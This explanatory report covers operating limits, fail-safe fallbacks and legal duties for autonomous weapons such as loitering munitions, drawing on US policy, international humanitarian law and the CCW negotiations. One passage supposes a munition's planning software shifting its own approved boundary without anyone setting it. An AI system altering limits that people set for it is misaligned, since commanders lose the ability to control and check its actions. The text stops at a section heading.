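# Operating limits and fail-safe behaviour for autonomous weapons

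## The basics: autonomous weapons, operating limits and fail-safe behaviour

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without further human action. Armed forces already use such weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes mines, close-in guns that fire on incoming missiles, and some munitions that circle over a battlefield until a target appears. Because nobody approves individual strikes, human control rests largely on limits that people set beforehand on how long the weapon may act, where, against what and in which conditions. United States policy also requires a weapon that cannot finish within its limits to end the engagement or get new input from an operator before continuing. States have argued over rules for these weapons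 for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, and Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that they have now given their experts until 2028 to continue.

### A thirty-minute mission

Suppose an air force needs to get its aircraft past a belt of air-defence radars whose exact positions it does not know. It sends a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, searches an area for a certain type of target and dives into one it finds. The munition is allowed to search a square ten kilometres on a side for 30 minutes.

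The mission is invented, but the weapon has a real counterpart in the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017), and its intended targets included radar installations from the start. IAI's brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), advertises it as "fully autonomous". Palladyne AI's sales page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, adds that users can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location, which is its appeal for this mission.

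The mission begins on the ground, where a commander approves the weapon's use and sets its limits. The munition may operate only inside the square, for half an hour after entering it, and may strike once, against a specified model of radar. The commander also sets a condition, such as that no friendly troops are inside the square. These approved limits on area, time, targets, number of engagements and conditions make up the operating envelope, within which the weapon may act.

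An operator, the person who activates, supervises or can redirect the weapon, then loads the limits and launches it. IAI's Harpy, for example, is sold in canisters for launch from trucks and ships. A weapon can be activated after it is launched. The ICRC defines activation as the point where the system no longer needs a person to select and engage targets, and argues that the attack legally starts then. Activation therefore happens at launch unless the munition needs a further signal on arrival before it can attack, in which case it happens with that signal.

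Transit takes 20 minutes. The munition may well pass a radar of the right model on the way, and it must leave that radar alone because it is not yet in the square. Once inside, its seeker picks up radar emissions and the software compares them with a stored description of the target, which the ICRC calls a target profile. A good enough match, inside the area and before the clock runs out, leads to selection, and the munition dives. For part of the dive an abort can still prevent the strike or move it somewhere safe; the last such moment is the point of no return. The sequence from selecting a target to applying force against it is the engagement. (The ICRC uses "engage" more narrowly, for applying force alone.)

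Radar crews know about weapons like the Harpy and can switch off their radars. According to Weapons Parade, an enthusiast site whose account deserves some caution, the Harpy breaks off its attack and returns to loitering if the radar stops transmitting.

The most important case for the rest of this report is when half an hour passes and no valid target has appeared. The munition still works, its warhead is live, and it has fuel left. Its fallback is what it is designed to do when, as here, it cannot finish its task within its operating envelope.

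### What the weapon can do and what it may do

Fuel and range are physical limits on the weapon. The 30 minutes and the square limit when and where it is permitted to act, and they can be far tighter. People often confuse these two kinds of limit.

The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, can fly for two hours, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Israel Aerospace Industries unveils 'Mini Harpy,' its new loitering munition*. If the munition in the example has the same endurance, it has 70 minutes of flight left after 20 minutes of transit and 30 of search. At an assumed 150 kilometres an hour, its remaining fuel would take it 175 kilometres in any direction. It could therefore reach an area of about 96,000 square kilometres, almost a thousand times the 100 square kilometres that the commander approved.

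The two sorts of limit also hold in different ways. An empty tank ends powered flight whatever the software does. A time limit or a boundary is only data on board, so it holds only while some component measures time and position correctly and can make the aircraft act on them. Weapons Parade's Harpy is supposed to destroy itself when it has spent its fuel without finding a target. That fallback is tied to the fuel limit, so it would do nothing at minute 30.

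Choosing a target is also different from describing a type of target. If an analyst had located a particular radar and the operator had sent the munition against it, a person would have chosen the target. In the example, people have only described a type of target, and the munition strikes whichever radar of that type transmits first. The United States Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) bases its classification on this difference. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a model of tank. The munition in the example is autonomous because people specified only a model of radar, anywhere in the square.

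Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on how people use it. The Department of Defense treats a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that maximise the chance that only targets they have selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on. So if the commander shrank the square to a few hundred metres around a radar that analysts had already found, the same munition would arguably count as semi-autonomous for that mission.

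### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Engineers in other fields have long had to decide what a machine should do when it cannot do its job. A fail-safe design moves to a state whose consequences are acceptable. *Failure state*, from the engineers' association IEEE, gives the standard example of a railway signal that defaults to stop. If the control cable on an old mechanical signal snaps, the arm returns to the danger position, which delays trains but hurts nobody.

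An airliner's flight controls cannot work like that, because an airliner in the air has no equivalent of waiting at a red signal. They have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep delivering their full function after a fault. Designers usually achieve this through redundancy. Three computers calculate the same command and a voter takes the majority, so one faulty computer does not change the output. If each computer fails during a flight with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of losing the majority is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With *p* at one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. This improvement depends on the failures being independent, and a software bug common to all three computers would eliminate it.

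The vocabulary of fail-safe behaviour is not fully settled. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, surveyed the definitions used in automotive engineering and other fields and found overlaps and some contradictions. Two points in their survey apply directly to weapons. The first, from work on real-time computing, is that a safe state is a condition of the thing being controlled, not of the computer controlling it. If a guidance computer detects a fault and shuts itself down in flight, nothing is steering the warhead. The second, from nuclear safety, is that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation. For example, a railway signal should turn red if its cable breaks, but it should not stop a burning train in a tunnel.

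For weapons, fail-safe has to mean something more modest than it does on the railway, namely that a failure or an unmet condition leads to the least harmful available outcome. The definition includes unmet conditions because at minute 30 nothing on the munition has broken. The Department of Defense defines failure broadly enough to include jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, but a search that finds nothing is a normal result. This case is also easier to design for, because every part of the munition is still available to carry out the fallback. After a real fault, the part that the fallback needs may be the one that has failed, as when a munition that can no longer determine its position cannot fly to a safe place to come down.

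### Why a flying warhead has no safe state

The American federal rules for automatic train control, *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, define a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury, occupational illness or damage to equipment when the system fails. A stationary train can come close to meeting this demanding standard, but none of the four broad options available to the munition at minute 30 does.

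The aircraft can keep flying. While its seeker is active, it remains a threat to people and objects in the area, and the commander's assessment of that area covered only half an hour. With the seeker off, it is less dangerous, but it will run out of fuel within 70 minutes and fall, with its warhead, on whatever is below.

The aircraft can land, or at least come down under control, but that leaves a live explosive charge where a farmer, a child or an enemy engineer may find it. Many such aircraft have little or no landing gear, so they land by crashing gently, and the shock may set off the warhead.

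A weapon that explodes in the air disposes of its charge at once. This may be nearly harmless over open sea or empty desert, but over a village the fragments fall on people who had nothing to do with the mission.

Returning shifts the danger onto the munition's own side, even though it sounds like the most responsible choice. The aircraft has to cross friendly air defences that may mistake it for an enemy, and it may pass over towns on the way. Someone then has to walk up to it and make the warhead safe. Returning is often not an option, since the Center for the Study of the Drone notes that a loitering munition, unlike other drones of its size, is not meant to come back.

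According to IEEE, a NASA spacecraft in trouble puts itself into a mode in which it generates enough power to survive and can receive commands from the ground. It can wait in that mode for days, if necessary, while engineers work out what to do. A loitering munition, by contrast, can wait only until its fuel runs out, and it carries a warhead above people the whole time.

The least bad option depends on what is below the aircraft, the aircraft's condition and who is nearby. Devices that destroy or disable the munition make some of the options less dangerous, but somebody still has to choose among them. In the example, they have to choose before launch unless an operator can step in later.

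### Why advance limits carry so much weight

With most weapons, a person applies force to a particular target at a particular time and place, and can judge that strike. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose which object will trigger a strike, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will happen. The ICRC therefore concludes that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires the people who launch the weapon to judge in advance every strike it could make across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes during that time. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints, because they keep the number of possible strikes small enough for a person to consider.

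In the example, the commander has to be satisfied about any radar of that model that might transmit anywhere in the square during the half-hour, including one parked beside a block of flats. The ICRC adds that a change that upsets the assessment becomes more likely with a larger area, a longer duration and a faster-moving situation. For illustration, if relevant changes, such as a column of refugees stopping near a radar, occurred at random at a rate of one per thousand square kilometres per hour, the expected number for 100 square kilometres and half an hour would be 0.05, and the chance of at least one would be about 5 percent. Doubling the sides of the square and allowing two hours would raise the expected number to 0.8 and the chance to about 55 percent. The rate is invented, but the expected number is proportional to the area multiplied by the duration, so reducing both lowers the risk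 considerably.

Radars are also an easy case. A military radar is a military objective by its nature and will very likely still be one in 30 minutes. The ICRC gives the opposite example of a utility truck that soldiers have taken over. A sensor may not be able to tell it from a similar truck full of fleeing civilians, and if the target description fits both, no limit on the weapon's operating time or area will correct that description.

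According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. The makers of the Mini Harpy promise control up to the last moment, including the power to stop an attack at any stage. Where that supervision works, advance limits are a backup. But the munition in the example is flying into an air-defence belt, where the enemy has good reason to jam its radio link. If the link fails, the munition's behaviour depends entirely on what people settled beforehand.

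Operating limits do not relieve users of their duties. The ICRC holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after launch. A 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarised in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, lists restrictions on how the weapon may be used as one of three types of control and calls for combining them.

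### Four working parts, and proof

Four things have to work for the munition over its square. People have to set limits that a machine can measure, so "the defended zone" has to become coordinates and "30 minutes" needs a starting point. The munition has to detect when it reaches a limit, which is difficult if the enemy is feeding it a false satellite position. It then needs a tolerable fallback that it can carry out with the height, fuel and working parts it has left. If the design returns the choice to a person, that operator needs a communications link, a usable picture of the situation and enough time to answer before the fuel runs out.

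Showing that the limits and fallbacks work is a separate problem, and probably the hardest one. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the ICRC asks under what conditions a user could be reasonably certain that only lawful targets will trigger the weapon, without disproportionate harm to civilians. The same question applies to the fallback. A test flight in which the time limit expires over an empty range, with clear radio and an accurate position estimate, is evidence about flights in those conditions. The worrying flights are those where the time limit expires over unsurveyed ground while the link is down and the position estimate is wrong. There are far too many such combinations to test them all in flight.

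## What policy and law require when a limit is reached

The most specific rule about a weapon that cannot finish within its limits is two sentences in an internal United States military policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive governs how the department designs, tests, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. The department issued the latest published wording in January 2023. The directive binds people inside the department, but it is not a statute or treaty, and the department can rewrite it.

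### The terminate-or-ask clause

The first of the two sentences requires weapons to complete engagements within "a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints, in line with what the commander and the operator intend. The second requires a weapon that cannot do this to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. An engineer who tried to build from this rule would have trouble with almost every phrase.

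The directive's glossary does not define "engagement". In the half-hour radar mission, no radar has transmitted by minute 30. If an engagement starts only when the weapon selects a target, none has started, so there is nothing to terminate. It would still be unreasonable to read the clause as permission to keep searching, because an engagement begun at minute 31 cannot fall within a 30-minute limit. But a munition that stops searching satisfies the wording, even though its warhead is live and it has 70 minutes of fuel left. The clause covers only the engagement, so it does not specify where the munition should go or what should happen to the explosive.

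The directive sets no maximum time or area. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. His conclusion follows from the text, but limits as wide as a month and an entire sea would still count as a timeframe and a geographic area.

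The clause does not mention target types or the number of engagements, though both are part of the operating envelope. A cap on engagements could count as one of the "operational constraints". The directive deals with targets elsewhere, for example by having senior reviewers check that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

The limits must match the intentions of the commander and the operator. No single number would suit every weapon the directive covers, which include a ship's gun that fires for a few seconds and a munition that circles for hours. But somebody has to turn those intentions into values the software can use, and the commander and operator may not intend quite the same thing. If the commander's half-hour starts at the edge of the square and the operator's starts at launch, their deadlines are 20 minutes apart, and the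 clause does not settle which one counts. A commander who wants very loose limits can also meet this requirement easily, although the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply.

"If unable to do so" requires a system on the munition, or a person monitoring it, to detect in advance that an engagement will not finish within the limit. The clause calls for engagements to be completed, not just started, within the limit. If the limit is *T* and an engagement takes *d* from selection to impact, the last permissible start is *T* − *d*. With a 30-minute limit and an assumed 40 seconds from selection to impact, the munition must not select a target after 29 minutes and 20 seconds. The estimate of *d* can be wrong, for instance because the radar moved. If the munition detects the error after the point of no return, it can no longer terminate the engagement.

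The word "or" lets the designer choose between terminating and asking the operator. A weapon with no radio can comply by always terminating. If the designer chooses to ask, the directive does not specify what the operator must see about the request or how much thought the answer needs. Pressing a button once to add half an hour would arguably count as input. The clause also does not require the operator to go back to the commander who approved the original limit. It sets no deadline for the reply, so the munition may wait until its fuel runs out.

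### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The first version of the directive, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012, contained a shorter form of the same clause.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing, training and doctrine must do | "Ensure" that weapons behave as the clause describes | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits named | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area, other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
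| If the weapon cannot finish within them | Terminate, or "seek" operator input | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input |
| Waiver of the senior review in urgent need | Possible, except for the legal review | Possible, with no exception stated for the legal review |

The added geographic limit closes a real gap. Under the 2012 wording, a munition with a half-hour limit and no boundary could have flown 75 kilometres from its starting point at the 150 kilometres an hour assumed earlier, and complied with the clause throughout. (Other parts of the directive, and the law, might still have ruled out the mission.)

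The change from "seek" to "obtain" may be the most important one in the clause for a weapon under jamming, though Scharre's note on the paragraph does not mention it. On a literal reading of the 2012 text, a munition that requested input and received no reply could continue, because it had sought input. Under the 2023 text, its only option would be to terminate, because it had not obtained any. It is hard to know whether the drafters had this in mind. The 2012 directive also had a separate rule on lost communications for certain semi-autonomous weapons.

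Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure", and as wording it is. But no amount of testing can ensure how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to confuse it, so the older standard could not be met. A standard of confidence is more realistic and could be more useful, provided that somebody decides how much confidence is sufficient. The directive does not give a figure, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expects these thresholds to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

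The rewrite made the clause on limits stricter about what a weapon must do, but it lets the department be less sure that the weapon will do it. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the rewrite, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. That seems fair for the directive as a whole, but the clause on limits changed more than his description suggests.

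### Who checks, and who can waive the check

The clause applies to every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, but senior officials check compliance only for some. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins, and again before fielding. The directive exempts several groups of weapons from this approval, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, so long as they fire on equipment and not on people. The directive does not apply to mines, which other treaties and rules cover.

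The Department of Defense repeats the terminate-or-ask requirement, in nearly the same words, in the list of things officials must verify before development, when the weapon is still a design. It omits the requirement from the list for the second review, before fielding. In that review, officials must confirm that tests have assessed performance and reliability under realistic conditions, and a thorough tester would check what happens when a time limit expires. The 2012 directive also included the requirement only in the first list.

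The glossary creates another weakness. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. At minute 31, after its time limit has passed, the munition destroys an enemy radar of the specified model inside the square. The commander intended American forces to destroy such radars, so the strike is arguably not an unintended engagement unless it hurt civilians. The directive explains "minimizing" failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". An evaluator who counts only unintended engagements could therefore record the strike as a success.

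In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review and approval requirements. The waiver's text does not cover the terminate-or-ask rule, so a weapon that skipped review would still be subject to it, but none of the three senior officials would have had to verify the design. The 2023 version also no longer exempts legal reviews from the waiver, although a different paragraph still requires the military services to conduct them.

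Congress has enacted a provision on this route, headed "Notification of waivers", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. The entry's summary says the provision also covers legal reviews in the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would go further by requiring the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. That phrase has been in the directive since 2012, and enacting it would prevent a future secretary from simply deleting it. But it concerns judgement in general, and enacting it would not by itself make the terminate-or-ask clause law.

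### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update is due by 3 September 2026.

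The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for a narrower revision. *Trump’s AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published in the week of the deadline, also treated the new text as forthcoming. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the update since. If it has not, the January 2023 directive remains in force.

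The lack of a public announcement is now weaker evidence that policy has not changed. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without telling the public. The unclassified but unpublished document describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility that the speed of future wars will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That statement about current practice can be true alongside the doctrine's description of future systems. If those systems come into use, fewer people will approve individual strikes and more will depend on the clause on limits.

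The memorandum contains no instruction to keep, strengthen or remove the clause. It calls for updates that ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and the stated aims of its policy include removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Some of its definitions would be relevant to drafting a new directive. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which fits well with asking an operator. "Robustness" means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. That is plainly desirable in a translation program but ambiguous in a weapon, because good performance outside the intended conditions could mean either a reliable fallback or continuing the attack. A new directive that borrowed the definition would need to specify which.

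The memorandum also orders agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A manufacturer therefore could not keep its own remote off-switch, and the military would have to control the means of stopping a weapon.

Gallego (2026), a United States senator, asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and doubted that 90 days allowed enough time for analysis. He warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, hoping that a host country would then restrict American bases or overflights. An enemy who understood a weapon's fallback behaviour might exploit that too. For example, if jamming reliably sends a munition home, the enemy has some influence over when an armed aircraft approaches friendly lines.

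### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The directive is American policy, but an older duty applies to many more countries. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those conducting an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one or has special protection. They must also do so if it becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. However, the ICRC regards a version of the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. That version requires each party to a conflict to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

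The treaty's drafters were thinking of people who could see what was happening, such as a pilot who arrives over a supposed barracks and finds a hospital. With an autonomous weapon, it is less obvious who must notice the problem and who must act on it. The article's wording does not settle this, because the paragraph on cancelling an attack names nobody, although the preceding one is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

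In the radar mission, refugees stop beside one of the radars at minute 12. An analyst watching video from another aircraft sees them, so the danger has become apparent to a person. If the radio link works, the operator can call off the munition or keep it away from that part of the square, and the duty applies much as it would to a pilot. If the enemy is jamming the link, nobody can call off or redirect the munition for the next 18 minutes.

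On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack no longer applies once the link is lost. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the paragraph binds only those who have the authority and "practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. Without a link, no one has that possibility. Defenders of this reading can point out that armies have long used weapons they cannot call back. A gunner who fires and then sees a child run into the target area has broken no rule if the decision to fire was sound.

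The ICRC reads the duty more broadly, as continuing after launch, so a commander who expects to lose contact has to plan for it by allowing less time, choosing an emptier area or not using the weapon. This seems the better reading for a loitering munition, because it searches for half an hour and strikes something that no person has picked out, whereas a shell lands within a minute or so, roughly where the gunner aimed it. If losing the link ended the duty, an armed force could also escape it by buying weapons without radios, which would be a strange result for a rule meant to protect civilians. The narrow reading still has some force, because law cannot require the impossible. But the commander did not have to launch under those conditions, and lawyers should examine that decision.

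A munition can do only part of what the duty requires. Designers can program it to break off an attack under set conditions, as the Harpy reportedly does when a radar stops transmitting. But a seeker that detects only radar signals cannot detect refugees. More capable sensors would help in some cases, though weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires knowing what the strike is for. The ICRC and the United States are in unusual agreement that the rules on attack impose obligations on people, not machines. An automatic abort is therefore a means for people to meet their duty, and they still hold that duty if it fails.

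On this account, a time limit has legal value because it caps how long a person might know that an attack has become unlawful but be unable to stop it. In the example, that period is 30 minutes plus any time an engagement is allowed to overrun. The limit has this value only if the fallback needs no help from the ground to stop the munition from attacking.

### Does an attack need boundaries?

The rules on precautions require people to verify an attack's objectives, weigh its expected harm and cancel it if the facts change. Some lawyers and campaigners, including the British organisation Article 36, argue that people can make these judgements meaningfully only if each attack is limited in time and space. They say the judgements would be meaningless for a weapon that could strike over an unlimited area or period.

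Suppose, as an extreme case, that a commander releases a swarm over a province for a month with permission to destroy any enemy vehicle. If the whole month counts as a single attack, one assessment on the first morning covers hundreds of strikes in places nobody has looked at since. If each strike counts as a separate attack, nobody has assessed any of them individually. Only restricting the swarm to a smaller area and a shorter period avoids both problems.

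Existing law probably implies that an attack has some boundary, but not where that boundary lies. Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, without specifying their length or size. On joining, several states declared that they would judge military advantage from an attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it, which favours a larger unit in that respect. States have also accepted weapons with long active lives, such as naval mines, though under special rules.

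Nor are time and area sufficient for drawing the boundary. The previous section used an invented rate of one relevant change per thousand square kilometres per hour. Call the rate *λ*, the area *A* and the time *t*. If changes are random and independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − e^(−*λAt*). To keep that chance below a chosen level *ε*, the commander needs

*A* × *t* ≤ −ln(1 − *ε*) / *λ*

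With *ε* at 5 percent, the product can be at most about 51 square kilometre-hours, and the mission uses 50. In a desert where relevant changes are ten times rarer, the limit at the same risk would be about 513, enough for five hours over the original square. In a city where they are 20 times more common, it would be about 2.6, enough for half an hour over roughly five square kilometres.

The formula supports the argument for boundaries, because for any positive rate of change there is a point beyond which the commander's picture of the area is no longer reliable. It also shows why a treaty could not sensibly set one figure for every battlefield. The formula needs values for the acceptable risk and the rate of change, and Article 57 supplies neither. Tighter limits also do not correct a bad judgement, since a ten-minute attack over a marketplace is short and clearly bounded but may still be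 a crime.

### What the experts drafted in Geneva

A group of governmental experts under the CCW has been trying to put such boundaries into an international text. Its December 2025 draft is more detailed than the American clause in several respects. It provides for limits on the types of target, on how long and how widely a weapon may operate, and on the number of engagements, and it refers to a defined perimeter. It also provides that a weapon should not significantly change its own mission parameters, a danger the directive does not explicitly mention.

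That last provision matters more as software becomes more capable. Suppose the munition's planning software learns that transmitting radars tend to be just east of the square and moves the boundary two kilometres. Every later check against the boundary will pass, even though the commander didn't set it there. The American clause covers this case indirectly, because a boundary that the software has moved no longer matches anyone's intentions. The word "significant" in the draft is vague. Re-routing around bad weather is presumably allowed and adding a target type is presumably not, but an extra five minutes could be argued either way.

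The draft also calls for timely deactivation and/or a mechanism for self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation once a weapon's limits run out. Self-destruct destroys the munition, self-deactivation leaves it inert because an essential component such as a battery has run down, and self-neutralisation uses a built-in device to make it inoperable. This fills the gap left by "terminate the engagement", which a weapon could do while still carrying a live warhead. But the "and/or" gives states a good deal of freedom, because a state could satisfy this wording with an off-switch that works only while there is a communications link, without any automatic device.

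The draft deals more with the munition itself than the directive does, and less with communication between the munition and its operator. The two texts would work well together, because an engineer could use the directive to decide whether an attack may continue and the draft to decide what happens to the weapon if the attack must stop.

The wording above comes from a draft, and drafts in these negotiations change up to the last day. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. On 21 November the treaty's Review Conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something between the two. For anyone designing a weapon now, the draft is a good indication of what many governments consider reasonable, but it creates no new obligation.

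### Why states disagree

The ICRC wants binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable to control or designed to target people. The rules would restrict other autonomous weapons by target, duration, area, scale and setting, and require that a person be able to intervene. The ICRC's main reason is that users need to judge every possible strike in advance, as described earlier.

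Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition also seek a treaty, built around "meaningful human control". They object that machines cannot make the judgements the law requires, that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful strike, and that killing people on the basis of a sensor reading is an affront to human dignity. The United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", as NDTV notes. Better fallbacks address only some of these objections. A munition that shuts down as designed at minute 30 may already have killed someone whom no person chose as a target, and the dignity objection would still apply to that death.

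The United States has long argued that existing law suffices, and it has resisted the term "human control". Its diplomats point out that control is not valuable in itself. A frightened gunner with full manual control may hit the wrong house, while an automatic guidance system may hit the right one, which is the outcome the law should promote. The diplomats prefer to ask whether a weapon carries out its users' intentions, with whatever level of human judgement suits the situation. The terminate-or-ask clause grew out of the same thinking, so its standard is the intentions of commander and operator. The drawback, as noted earlier, is that an outside observer cannot check an intention as easily as a perimeter or a timer.

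Türkiye rejects the idea that human control must mean constant direct control. Taken literally, a requirement of constant control would outlaw the radar munition as soon as its link failed. It would also leave most of the limits in the experts' draft with little purpose, since a person would be steering all along. Opponents of autonomous weapons could accept Türkiye's point and still set a demanding standard by requiring that a person be able to intervene most of the time and that the weapon have a reliable fallback for the rest.

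Russia also holds that existing law is enough. It opposes a new binding instrument and says each state should decide how to exercise control. Russian representatives have argued that automation can make strikes more accurate, and that it is too early to restrict weapons that states have not managed to define. Automation may make some weapons more accurate, but this is not an argument against limits, because a 30-minute timer does not make an anti-radar weapon less accurate. The argument about definitions has become harder to sustain after more than a decade of talks, particularly as several armed forces already use such weapons and the Pentagon has had a working definition since 2012.

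The United States and dozens of other governments have agreed on the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Its safeguards include the ability to respond when a deployed system shows unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. The wording closely follows one of the ethical principles that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020 and incorporated in the directive. This safeguard does not cover the munition that reaches minute 30 without finding a radar, because that munition has behaved as intended. A government could therefore follow the declaration in full and still have no plan for it.

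## How limits on time, area, targets and conditions are set

Other people settle much of what a commander can choose before the commander approves a half-hour search. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) and the ICRC mentioned earlier, describes the process from first requirements to use. Early on, engineers decide which limits the weapon can hold. If they build a munition without a clock that the operator can set, no commander can limit its search to half an hour. Testers and legal reviewers then work out the widest settings that the evidence supports. For each mission, the commander picks settings within those, usually with advice from intelligence officers and lawyers, and the operator enters them.

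SIPRI insists that early decisions cannot replace control at the point of use. An engineer can make sure that a munition stays within a set boundary, but cannot know years in advance where refugees will be during an attack.

### Target type

Engineers have more influence over the limit on targets than over the other limits. They build the target profile from recordings of the object, using whatever the sensors can measure, such as heat, weight, speed, shape or radio emissions. For the radar munition, the profile might be a band of frequencies, a pattern of pulses and the minimum match score at which the software treats a signal as the specified radar. The commander picks a profile from a library and may be able to adjust the minimum score.

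None of those units is a legal category. SIPRI gives the example of a bridge that an enemy column has already crossed. Destroying it may no longer bring any military advantage, but it looks the same to a sensor. In a working paper for the Geneva experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, like the radar.

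Requiring a higher match score reduces the risk of attacking the wrong object, but the weapon will also miss more real targets. An enemy who knows the profile can change the target's appearance or build decoys that fit it. The commander also needs to know what else in the area could match, because a profile that is acceptable over open sea can be reckless over a motorway. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing which objects other than enemy vehicles could trigger a strike.

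### Area

Mission planners draw the area on a map, and the munition stores it as a list of coordinates, ideally with a minimum and maximum height in metres. The area limit guards against striking the right kind of object in the wrong place, such as an identical radar across a border. Planners start with the area where intelligence officers think the targets are, then exclude the places the weapon must avoid. SIPRI suggests that they mark schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be.

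The age of the intelligence largely determines how big the area has to be. Suppose a reconnaissance drone spots a mobile missile launcher that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour. If the ground lets it drive in any direction, after ten minutes it could be anywhere within a five-kilometre radius, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After an hour the radius is 30 kilometres and the area is more than 2,800 square kilometres. Because the area grows with the square of the delay, a commander with old information is under pressure to approve a huge search area that nobody has examined. It is usually better to locate the launcher again first.

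Fragments can fly past the boundary on where a munition may strike. SIPRI lists the weapon's effects as a separate thing to limit, and expects users to know the type and number of munitions an attack can deliver. Planners have to leave a margin inside the boundary for these effects and for errors in the munition's estimate of its own position.

### Time

A time limit helps prevent the weapon from acting on outdated information about the area. The commander sets it in minutes from a defined starting event, based on the age of the last survey and an estimate of how quickly the situation changes.

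Suppose the commander will not rely on a survey more than *M* minutes old. If the survey is *a* minutes old at launch and transit takes *b* minutes, the search can last at most

*T* = *M* − *a* − *b*

If the survey may be at most 90 minutes old and is 40 minutes old at the planned launch time, the 20-minute transit in the example leaves the munition 30 minutes in the square. If a fault on the launch truck delays take-off by 15 minutes, only 15 minutes remain. A countdown that starts when the munition enters the square would still allow 30 minutes. Giving the munition a clock time at which its permission expires avoids this mistake.

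SIPRI also counts switching the weapon off remotely as a limit on duration, though jamming can prevent it.

### A search among lookalikes

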